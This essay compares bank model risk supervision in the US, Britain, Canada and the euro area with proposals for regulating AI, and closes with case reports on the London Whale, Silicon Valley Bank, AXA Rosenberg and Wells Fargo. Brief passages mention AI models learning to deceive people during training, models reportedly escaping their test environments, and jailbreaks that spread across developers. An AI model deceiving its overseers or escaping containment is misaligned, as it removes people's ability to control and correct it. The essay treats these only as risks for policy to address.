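This is close to the consequence-based scope of 2011, but it doesn't fit well with the April 2026 guidance. The transfer agent's rule is deterministic and has no statistical theory behind it, so it isn't a model under the April text. In November the OCC used the same kind of agent to illustrate higher risk. These positions are compatible because the April text covers estimates, and the agent takes actions instead of producing them. Still, a bank that listed only what meets the April definition would leave the agent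 out.

A compute threshold would reverse the ranking of the OCC's two systems, placing the drafting assistant above the transfer agent, because the assistant might run on a frontier model while the agent needed no training. The bank is right to treat its own drafting as low-risk, but its assessment covers only that use, and someone elsewhere could use the same model to attack the bank.

The OCC's framework also changes what a bank assesses. In 2011 it was the model, but now a bank may assess each use case before deployment and again after material changes. A bank that used one language model for drafting, fraud alerts and customer service would assess each of the three uses separately. According to Morrison Foerster, a complete inventory may support these assessments. The bank can also adjust how often it checks a system, and how independent those checks are, when the system gives different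 answers to the same question or a vendor updates it continuously.

Almost everything in the framework is optional. It mostly uses "may" and "could", and the OCC stated that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Banks need not even use it to assess their own AI, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) noted. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the framework nevertheless shows what examiners may consider, so a careful bank has reason to read it closely.

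The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and said it does not require banks to add up AI risk across the whole bank. AI can cause credit losses or compliance failures, and the bank should manage those under its existing arrangements. This avoids duplicate work but could make it harder to see that forty agents in different departments all depend on one vendor's model. Internal reports may cover such concentrations, but the OCC does not require them to.

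### Britain, Canada and the euro area

CRA describes the 2011 US guidance as the template for model risk supervision around the world. The British and Canadian versions have since moved towards a wider definition of a model.

The British expectations, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), took effect in May 2024. They apply only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have approval to calculate capital requirements with internal models. The regulator had first proposed to include all firms of these types, in proportion to their size. It narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled its definition of a simpler firm, according to its accompanying policy statement, *PS6/23* (2023). The regulator still expected every firm to manage the risks of its models.

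For the firms it covers, SS1/23 goes further than either US text. A quantitative method can count as a model even if its output is qualitative, because the regulator wanted to include systems such as those that recommend products to customers. Banks should also consider applying parts of the framework to complex deterministic methods that matter to business decisions; the regulator's examples are electronic trading and anti-money-laundering systems. Each firm must be able to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk management.

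The Prudential Regulation Authority had asked whether these principles were sufficient for AI and machine learning. Of the 26 respondents, 11 answered this question and broadly agreed that they were sufficient. They also raised difficulties with bias, explaining results, and models that frequently readjust themselves. Such a model could change substantially through many small steps, each too small to trigger a new test, and the regulator expected firms to manage that risk. The consultation began in 2022, so most respondents were probably thinking of machine learning in credit and trading rather than language models.

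Canada's version has the widest scope. From May 1, 2027, *Guideline E-23* from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the country's federal supervisor, will apply to banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. It covers all models regardless of source or purpose, according to the law firm Torys in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results". According to the law firm DWW, this includes models used for human resources or administration. A language model that summarises complaints would therefore seem to qualify.

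Some commenters on the draft thought this definition was too broad. OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". But it dropped its proposal to include federally regulated pension plans, partly because they already had other guidance on managing risk.

The European Central Bank's 2025 guide to internal models is narrower. It covers the models banks use to calculate regulatory capital for credit, market and counterparty risk (the risk that the other party to a trade will default). According to CRA, the guide has a section on machine learning, and the expectations behind it have the force of binding regulation. The guide would cover a machine-learning model that estimates defaults for a capital calculation, but not a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The EU regulates AI in lending to individuals mainly through the AI Act.

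The number of models covered, the number of firms covered and the strength of the obligation can vary separately. Britain defines "model" broadly but applies its rules to relatively few firms. Canada also uses a broad definition, and its rules cover nearly all federally regulated institutions. The euro area has stronger requirements for a small class of models.

### Whether the US change counts against covering every model

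The agencies have not published any finding that checks on minor models rarely revealed anything important, or that banks which did fewer of them had no more failures. Either finding would make the 2026 revision good evidence against universal coverage. Still, their examiners spent fifteen years looking at how banks applied the old guidance, and their judgement that effort should go to the material models deserves some weight. Practitioners' relief is weaker evidence, because the revision would reduce their work whether or not the checks were useful.

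The timing suggests that policy mattered more, because regulators were also proposing changes too broad to have all come from experience with models. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to define "unsafe or unsound practice" and to revise how examiners issue formal findings, so that supervision would focus on material financial risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also records a proposal, made the same day, to stop criticising banks over risks to their reputation. Six months later, the new description of model risk omitted damage to reputation. The OCC also proposed raising the asset threshold for its stricter risk governance standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC proposes to raise threshold for applying guidelines establishing heightened standards*.

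The change in enforcement remains controversial. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. The dispute is about how much pressure examiners should apply, and someone on either side could still want banks to list every model.

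The idea that effort should match consequences justifies only part of the revision. It supports lighter treatment of minor models, but not the exclusion of generative AI or of methods that aren't complex, because banks can use either for important decisions. The agencies cited novelty as their reason for excluding generative AI. Novelty is a reason to doubt that the old tests will work, but it doesn't suggest that failures will do little harm.

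British and Canadian supervisors knew of the same US experience but chose broader definitions of a model than the US did. Their choice is not evidence that wide coverage works, and the Canadian guideline has yet to take effect. From May 2027 it should be possible to compare large Canadian banks, which must manage the risk of all their models, with large US banks, which may do little about minor ones. The comparison will be informative only if banks or supervisors in both countries record model failures, including failures of models that a US bank never had to validate.

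## Arguments for and against covering every consequential model

Until such a comparison exists, much of the case for wide or narrow coverage rests on reasoning about where harm comes from and what oversight costs. Writers who use bank supervision as a pattern for AI oversight also disagree about how wide coverage should be. Several borrow its close attention to large firms but not its list of every model.

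### Harm depends on use

The main argument for wide coverage is that a model's power is a poor guide to the harm it will do. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

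An article in Fortune (2026) applies similar reasoning to testing before release. Regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, every setting and every tool, including tools that don't exist yet. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead.

These arguments support checking AI where people use it, as banks did with the models they bought, but they don't show that anyone needs a complete list of models. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in defences such as email scanners, but they still want experts to test new models for early warning of what attackers could do with them. In a short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right, because a model that could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself would need safeguards before thousands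 of people had access to it.

### Small models that fail together

Another argument for wide coverage is that models that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, question whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less computing power to train. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Together the two could pose a serious risk that a threshold applied to each model separately could miss.

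The same thing can happen across companies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that a technique for getting around a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) may work on similar systems at several AI companies before any of them has finished its own review.

None of these writers concludes that the law should cover every model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole, since it controls both models in their example. Mehta wants a public body to watch for risks that build up across the leading developers, and would spare small projects from heavy compliance work. A list of models would help with joint failures only if it recorded what the models have in common, such as a vendor or a source of data.

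### What a list can reveal

Anyone who selects models by their consequences first has to find the consequential ones. A compute threshold avoids this problem because each developer can check whether its own compute use exceeds the threshold.

But people can still rank the items on a complete list by the wrong features. Silicon Valley Bank had a record of every deposit before it collapsed in 2023. An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes how banks and their supervisors classified deposits at the time, separating core from non-core and retail from wholesale. When the market lost confidence in the bank, the distinction that suddenly mattered was whether deposits were insured.

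A list also helps someone notice when a minor model becomes important, as with the ATM forecasts, but this works best when models change slowly. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that bank model risk management largely assumes that a validated model will behave consistently until its next review. If a vendor updates a language model every month, an annual review will miss most of the versions a firm used. The firm would therefore also need to review the AI systems on its list at other times, such as when the number of users jumps or a system gains permission to spend money.

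### Scarce reviewers and routine paperwork

The most practical objection to covering every consequential model is that few people can supervise them well. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even with unlimited money, legislators and regulators would be short of time, attention and technical skill. They would concentrate on the five to ten US companies at the frontier, and offer the example of a rule covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, uses bank supervision as a template and would also start with the most capable developers. Wills warns that a supervisor's remit may grow and draw attention away from the most serious risks.

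Under bank supervision, banks did most of the model checking themselves. This approach requires fewer government staff, but every firm needs skilled people. A large bank has a validation department, but a chain of dental clinics does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that compliance duties tend to move decisions about AI up to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that general-purpose technologies spread better when many people can experiment with them.

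Routine review can also turn into paperwork. Kelly (2026), a former bank regulator who now consults on model risk, writes in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* that the 2011 guidance led to "check-box validations" that protected banks from criticism more than from losses. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, asked regulators to leave out low-risk AI tools and to focus on results rather than procedural checklists, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

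The complaint is plausible, although Kelly gives no figures and the institute's members would save money under its proposal. The complaint applies mainly to putting minor models through a standard set of tests, since a short inventory entry requires little paperwork. Kelly still wants policymakers to draw on the bank approach when they write rules for AI.

### Disputes over what counts as consequential

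A rule for "consequential" systems is open to dispute over what "consequential" means. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other opportunities or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill might have covered a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determined who saw the advertisement.

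Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, calls a threshold based on compute and spending "self-executing", meaning that a company's own engineers and lawyers can tell whether the law applies. Firms that judge how consequential their own models are have more room to decide that the law doesn't apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and as a result very few complied.

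Compute figures can also be disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the computing used in a training run that failed and had to restart.

Lawmakers can also express consequences as a number. The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, an example that Bommasani and colleagues use. A user count is a crude measure of harm, but it does indicate how many people a failure could reach.

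Banks could tolerate a vague word like "material" partly because the 2011 guidance wasn't law. A bank that misjudged a model's importance usually faced a discussion with its examiner. A statute that imposes fines needs to define more clearly which models it covers.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

The argument for concentrating on a few models is strongest where harm could come before any ordinary use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early statement of this position, argues for treating the most capable models separately because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and those abilities are hard to keep from spreading. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly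 agreed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model may learn to deceive people during training. Its users could do little to detect this and might be among the victims, so rules for users would not help much. Some risks don't involve use at all, such as a foreign government stealing a powerful training method. The Cato Institute (2026) cites recent incidents in which models that developers were using internally escaped their test environments.

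A supporter of wide coverage could reply that an inventory of internal uses would have listed the escaped models. But the entries would have described only the models' intended uses. To find out what a model can do, the developer needs capability tests, whatever rule brought the model under oversight.

### Comparing expected losses

An invented example shows why people who accept all these arguments can still disagree about scope. Suppose an economy has 1,000 small models, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $2 million loss, and one frontier model that could cause a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size.

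| Source of risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small models | 1% each | $2 million each | $20 million |
| Frontier model, higher estimate | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Frontier model, lower estimate | 0.01% | $100 billion | $10 million |

The frontier model accounts for five times as much expected loss as all the small models together at the higher estimate, and half as much at the lower one. The expected losses are equal when the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in 5,000.

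People can correct the figure for the small models from experience. About ten should fail each year, and if the true rate were 2 percent, about 20 would fail, which people would probably notice within a year or two. Experience would help much less with the frontier estimate. Suppose five developers each run such a model for ten years without a catastrophe. The chance of that record would be 95 percent if the yearly risk per model were 0.1 percent, and 99.5 percent if it were 0.01 percent. Fifty model-years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help people choose between the estimates, and the models would have changed greatly in the meantime. People can use capability tests and near misses to help judge the probability, but they cannot back-test it.

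The ranking also doesn't show how much to spend on oversight, because oversight is worth only the losses it prevents. Each small model has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. A full validation that halved this loss would save $10,000 a year, but it would cost about $23,000 for six weeks of work by a validator who costs $200,000 a year, so it would not be worth repeating every year. A one-day check would cost about $800 and would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 4 percent.

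For the frontier model, a $3 million review that halved the risk would be worthwhile at either estimate, because it would reduce the expected loss by at least $5 million. A delay that also halved the risk but cost $30 million would be worthwhile only at the higher estimate. The uncertainty about the probability therefore matters most when regulators consider expensive measures.

Expected loss also doesn't show the risk of models failing together. If the small models fail independently and their expected loss is $20 million a year, losses above $40 million in a year will be rare. If they all share one flaw and fail together once a century, the expected loss is the same, but the full $2 billion is lost at once.

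### Who bears the loss

When a bank's model fails, the bank's owners usually lose money first, so the bank has its own reason to find the error. This helps explain why supervisors could leave so much to the bank's judgement. Harm from AI, by contrast, falls largely on outsiders.

Suppose the developer in the example expects to pay only 1 percent of a $100 billion loss, because most lawsuits would fail or its money would run out. At the higher estimate, society's expected loss from the model is $100 million a year, but the developer's is only $1 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would spend no more than $1 million to remove the entire risk.

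Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, since they profit from beneficial ones, but that the law has no way to make them. Another article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that no company in the industry has an incentive to absorb the full cost of solving the problem. It presents finance as a better precedent for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies compete across borders in both industries.

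Banks differ from AI developers in degree, not in kind. In spring 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, whose failures were three of the four largest in US history by nominal assets, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026). The authorities took emergency measures to stop the panic from spreading. Peter Conti-Brown, a professor of financial regulation at the Wharton School, and a co-author argue that banks are the first to manage risk but the public bears whatever risk remains, because the government has in effect guaranteed the financial system. An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) says the basic purpose of financial regulation is to align private interests with those of society.

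Banks needed outside supervision even with their own money at stake, and there is evidence that some skew the risk estimates that set their capital. AI developers have less at stake relative to the harm they could do, which makes their own rankings of models less trustworthy. The same applies to firms that use AI. For example, an employer whose screening software rejects good applicants may never notice a loss.

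Under the 2026 definition of model risk, the employer could truthfully record its screening software as immaterial. An inventory for AI would have to rank systems by the harm to everyone affected, and someone outside the firm would have to check the rankings.

### A light duty for all and heavy duties for a few

Wide and narrow coverage can be combined. Firms would list all their consequential AI systems and give most of them a brief check, while developers of the most dangerous models would face extensive testing and close supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is compatible with this, since it is limited to frontier AI and does not consider how to regulate narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

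Bommasani and colleagues reject using any single measure to decide which models to cover. They think compute, if regulators use it at all, works best as an easy first filter for models that may deserve a closer look. They note that the EU's AI Act also lets the regulator consider a model's reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

Mehta goes further and combines power and use in one formula. "Effective compute-at-risk" is

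ECAR = C × A × R,

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. A model with one-hundredth of the maximum reach therefore scores one-hundredth as much as an otherwise identical model with full reach. A powerful model locked in a laboratory would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for any model above a capability threshold. That correction is needed because a model's reach can grow quickly once a developer connects it to other systems.

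The light duty could be used to measure each model's reach. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers may not know how people use their models, especially when anyone can download them. If each firm recorded which model each of its important systems used, a public body could add up the entries and might discover that thousands of hospitals and lenders depended on the same one. Bank inventories don't provide this total, because each bank keeps its own. But collecting firms' records in one place would create an attractive target for hackers, a danger Wills raises about supervisors' access to company information.

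Firms and a central body could divide the testing in a similar way. Kelly suggests that a nonprofit self-regulatory organization, in which an industry sets and enforces rules for its members, could test a vendor's model with access to the vendor's confidential data and code. Each bank would then test only its own use of the model. This would spare hundreds of customers from repeating the same tests without the information they need to do them well. An article in Lawfare (2026) proposes a government-supervised self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

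Under a combined approach, firms would still dispute which systems were consequential enough to list and which deserved the heavier duties, and the light duty could grow heavier over the years. But if a firm listed a system and ranked it too low, the system would still be on record, and an auditor could find it and raise its ranking.

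## Case reports of bank model failures

A record of a model helps only if somebody acts on it. Official findings on four failures show what people did with the information they had. Three of the failures happened at US banks covered by the 2011 guidance, and the fourth happened at an asset manager that it did not cover.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Their trades were so large that the press called the unknown trader behind them the "London Whale". The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which collected nearly 90,000 documents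 and listened to recorded phone calls.

In late 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which would lower the bank's capital requirement. Banks usually do this by selling risky assets. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the credit traders, sent his superiors a plan to cut $13 billion by the end of March, $7 billion of it by changing models. A new value-at-risk (VaR) model would contribute only about $0.5 billion of that $7 billion, but VaR also limited how much the traders could buy.

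The office's limit on one-day VaR at 95 percent confidence was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. On January 16, 2012, the traders' purchases pushed both the office and the bank over their limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days. Risk staff told senior managers that a new model would soon reduce the office's VaR by 44 percent. On January 23 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

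Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders, had built the new model. He had never designed a VaR model before, and he told the Subcommittee that Martin-Artajo had pressed him hard to finish. He and the traders believed, with some evidence, that the old model overstated risk. At 95 percent confidence, losses should exceed VaR on 12 or 13 trading days a year, but Hagan said the bank had no such days in the previous year. That was a good reason to re-examine the old model, but it didn't show that the new one was right. The portfolio had also grown from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, measured by the net face value of its contracts, so the past year's losses were a poor guide to the next year's.

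### A hurried approval

JPMorgan's validators, the Model Review Group, examined the new model and found operational and mathematical problems. They noted that staff would calculate VaR by hand on spreadsheets, called this "error prone", and asked for plans to fix it. Nobody set deadlines for the plans or completed them. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time the validators did only limited back-testing because the office lacked the data for more.

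Martin-Artajo had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". JPMorgan later conceded that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the model's flaws. Staff agreed by email that if the January tests looked all right, the office should start using the model before the review was complete. The bank approved the model on January 30 and applied it retroactively from January 27. VaR for January 27 was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

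Hagan also ran the model. He said he never received enough money to automate the data feed, so he entered trading data into several spreadsheets every day, often for hours. JPMorgan's internal task force reported in January 2013 that one of the formulas miscalculated how much a rate had changed. It was supposed to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but it divided by their sum instead.

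The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Since the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the mistake halved every change. A rise from 1.00 to 1.10 percent, for example, would be calculated as an increase of about 4.8 percent (0.10 divided by 2.10) instead of about 9.5 percent (0.10 divided by 1.05). The task force thought the mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR.

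The mistake may not explain the whole drop in VaR, because the new model also differed from the old one by design. Hagan told the Subcommittee that he had never fully understood the old model and did not know exactly why his own gave lower results. Comparing the two models side by side might have exposed the error, but the task force found that the validators never did so.

The bank also considered lowering the office's VaR limit from $95 million to $70 million when it changed the model, but didn't. The new model took the traders from $37 million over their limit to $29 million under it, with the same positions. Under a $70 million limit they would have had only $4 million to spare. By the end of March they had tripled the portfolio to $157 billion. On April 6 the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, while the old one would have put it at $192 million.

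### The $6.3 billion warning

A second model, the comprehensive risk measure, produced very different results. It estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in highly stressed markets, at 99 percent confidence. The estimate rose from about $2 billion on January 4 to $3.2 billion on January 18. Technical problems then stopped the calculation for five weeks. The next result, which reached the office in early March, was $6.3 billion.

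Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". He later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had meant they were unreliable. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model risk group, replied that the model had not changed and that a $33 billion increase in the traders' positions explained the rise. Martin-Artajo disputed both the size of the increase and the method.

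Hagan then looked for the lowest total he could get by dividing the trades between two capital models. A colleague in the model group advised him not to put such things in email, but the group helped him, and the bank let him design the initial division.

On March 23, Ina Drew, the head of the office, ordered the traders to stop trading. By then they had made their largest purchases, which added $40 billion of positions in March. The portfolio had lost $719 million by the end of that month, $2 billion by May and $4.4 billion by the end of June. In May the bank replaced the new VaR model with the old one.

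The final loss was very close to the model's $6.3 billion estimate, but this was partly luck. The model estimated a bad outcome for the positions held on February 22, and the traders bought much more afterwards. The model was still right that the loss could reach billions, which the office's own risk staff found hard to imagine.

### What the bank's checks lacked

All this happened within about a year of the 2011 guidance. The validators had reviewed the new VaR model, the chief executive had received an email about its expected effect, and the bank had sent the OCC notices of the change. A more complete model inventory would therefore have made no difference.

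The validators were independent of the traders and correctly identified the manual spreadsheets as a weakness. But they approved the model without waiting for the spreadsheets to be fixed, so they either lacked or did not use the influence that effective challenge requires. Venkatakrishnan gave a sound answer to the traders' objections, but Drew accepted it only after the damage was done.

The OCC did no better at first and did not ask how the office had halved its risk figure overnight. In November 2012, after the losses, it concluded that JPMorgan's management of VaR models was weak and constituted an unsafe and unsound practice. It also found that the bank was using several VaR models without proper internal review, although this one had been through the review process.

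An OCC official told the Subcommittee that without the rushed approval the traders would have had to reduce their risk. That assumes managers would have enforced the limit, but between January and April the office broke its various risk limits and loss advisories more than 330 times, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. They might have done the same if the VaR figure had been correct.

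The Subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers measured risk. This test is easy to apply because an examiner doesn't need to understand the mathematics to see that a bank's estimate of its risk has halved while its positions have stayed the same. Some of these changes will be real improvements, so an examiner can use the test only to choose which models to investigate.

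### Silicon Valley Bank changes an assumption

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. The bank used its models to make its risk look smaller, as JPMorgan's traders had, but the models did not cause the failure.

The bank measured its long-term exposure to interest rates by the economic value of equity, which is the present value of its assets minus the present value of its debts. Analysts raise interest rates in the model and see how far this value falls. The size of the fall depends on how long depositors will keep their money in the bank without demanding more interest. The bank has to estimate this, since many depositors can withdraw their money at any time.

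An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. A bank has $100 million of bonds and $92 million of deposits, which leaves $8 million of equity. Interest rates rise by one percentage point. As a rule of thumb, the value of a bond or debt then falls by 1 percent for each year of its duration, which is roughly the average time until the money is due. The bonds have a duration of five years.

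| | Deposits assumed to have a two-year duration | Deposits assumed to have a four-year duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of the bonds | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Fall in value of the deposits owed | $1.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Fall in economic value of equity | $3.2 million | $1.3 million |
| Share of equity lost | 40% | 17% |

A bank with a 25 percent limit can end a breach by moving from the first column to the second, even though its bonds and deposits stay the same.

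In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits in a model, and its breach of a limit on interest-rate risk disappeared for a while. The bank had exceeded the limit on and off since 2017, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure. (SVBFG is the bank's parent company.) The bank based the change on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve considered the change poorly supported because many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data and its customers were unusual. Rising interest rates also tend to shorten the duration of deposits. The breach returned later in 2022 as rates rose and customers moved money into interest-bearing accounts.

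The bank did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a 30-day shortfall of about $18 billion. In October, managers changed two sets of assumptions. One change reduced the amount the bank needed by about $8 billion, and the other by about $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish the managers' intent, but it rejected changing assumptions as a way to get back within a limit.

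### Who knew about the bank's models

Internal auditors had reported wrong data and poor governance in the bank's interest-rate modeling since December 2020, but the Federal Reserve found that the auditors lacked the standing to get the problems fixed. The group that should have challenged the models mostly collaborated with the business. The bank did no back-testing and rarely tested how sensitive its results were to key assumptions.

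Another of the bank's models forecast that its interest income would rise with interest rates, but income fell. In November 2022, four months before the bank failed, examiners issued a formal finding that the model's simulations were unreliable.

Information about the limit also failed to reach people who could have acted on it. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that managers had told the full board. Investors had even less information because the bank dropped the measure from its annual report after publishing it for a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*.

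Supervisors knew about the breach. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that a monitoring report for the end of 2021 recorded it, and in January 2022 the bank told its supervisors that it was considering longer deposit durations. Examiners had already noticed the lack of back-testing in 2020 and 2021, but had raised such problems only as advice or spoken remarks. In some examinations, one person had two or three weeks to review interest-rate risk, the investment portfolio, liquidity and model risk management. The supervisors postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023, but the bank failed before then.

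The Federal Reserve's Inspector General also concluded that examiners should have looked closely at how rising rates would affect the bank's securities, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk*. Examiners would not have needed advanced mathematics to do this, because the bank used only the most basic measures of interest-rate risk and its models assumed that short-term and long-term rates would always move by the same amount.

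### How a size threshold delayed stricter supervision

The Federal Reserve supervises banks in groups based on their assets. In July 2018 it raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* estimates that this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. In the meantime the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by over 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

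When the bank moved into the group for large banks in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20, and the larger team soon reached different conclusions. In May 2021 supervisors had rated the bank's liquidity "Strong", the top rating. In November, after a more thorough examination, they issued six findings about basic weaknesses in how it managed liquidity. The bank kept growing in between, but weaknesses this basic had probably existed for some time.

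Some requirements had long transition periods. The bank's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but supervisors would not have stress-tested it until 2024. Under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have needed more assets it could sell quickly. The Federal Reserve calculated that it would have been about 9 percent short of that requirement in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. The bank might have responded to the requirement by holding more of these assets or by staying small enough to avoid it.

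The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* acknowledges that stricter rules may not have prevented the bank's failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported an argument that the general standards for all banks were more likely to catch these problems than the extra rules for large ones. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had been assertive enough but focused on compliance processes and immaterial risks. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, which fits that complaint.

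The case therefore counts against relying on either a rule that applies at any size or a size threshold alone. The 2011 guidance covered the bank's models throughout, but one examiner with a few weeks could do little to apply it. The size threshold brought a capable team, but only in March 2021, when the bank was already well into its rapid growth. Designers of a threshold for AI developers could reduce this delay by starting the stricter duties as a developer approaches the threshold and by keeping transition periods short for fast-growing developers.

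### AXA Rosenberg hides a coding error

AXA Rosenberg was an asset manager that used a computer model to choose shares for its clients. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimizer, used those estimates to select a portfolio. In February 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that programmers had made an error in 2007 when they linked the two parts. Some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale.

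The optimizer might receive a risk of 4 percent as 0.04 and other risks of the same size as 4. It would then treat the first as a hundred times smaller and do almost nothing to limit it. A validator could have found the fault with a simple sensitivity test, by doubling one of the affected risks and checking whether the portfolio changed. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate procedures for ensuring the model worked as intended.

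An employee discovered the error in June 2009 and told senior managers. According to the SEC, a senior official told others to keep quiet about it and refused to have it fixed at that time. AXA Rosenberg blamed market volatility for the model's poor results. It told the SEC about the error in March 2010, after learning that examiners were about to visit, and told its clients the following month. The firm agreed to pay $217 million to clients for their losses and a $25 million penalty.

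The firm could hardly have overlooked the model, since its business depended on it. The person who found the error lacked the authority to correct it. An inventory kept by the firm's managers would not have helped unless someone outside their control could read the model's entry and talk to the staff.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

Wells Fargo used a software tool to help decide which struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. In 2018 it disclosed that the tool had miscalculated attorneys' fees in some foreclosure cases. Because the fees counted towards the decision, the bank had denied easier terms to borrowers who should have qualified, or had never offered them. By November 2018 it had identified about 870 such customers, going back to 2010. It had completed a foreclosure in about 545 of these cases.

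In December 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer finance law, found that Wells Fargo had wrongly denied thousands of mortgage modifications over at least seven years and had known of the problem for years before addressing it.

Whether the 2026 definition of a model would cover such a tool depends on what else the tool did. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as adding up fees and comparing the total with a fixed limit. But a federal relief programme of the time also required lenders to estimate whether a modification would bring in more money than a foreclosure, which meant forecasting default. A tool that made this estimate would probably be complex enough to count as a model, and its validators should then check inputs such as the fees. A bank that kept the two calculations in separate programs could exclude the one with the error. It might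 also have done so under the 2011 guidance by calling that program a tool rather than a model.

Even if the tool counted as a model, the bank could have considered it immaterial. Wells Fargo first set aside $8 million to compensate customers, when it was earning more than $20 billion a year. The error was tiny by the 2026 guidance's purely financial measure until regulators imposed penalties, even though the consequences were severe for any family that lost its home.

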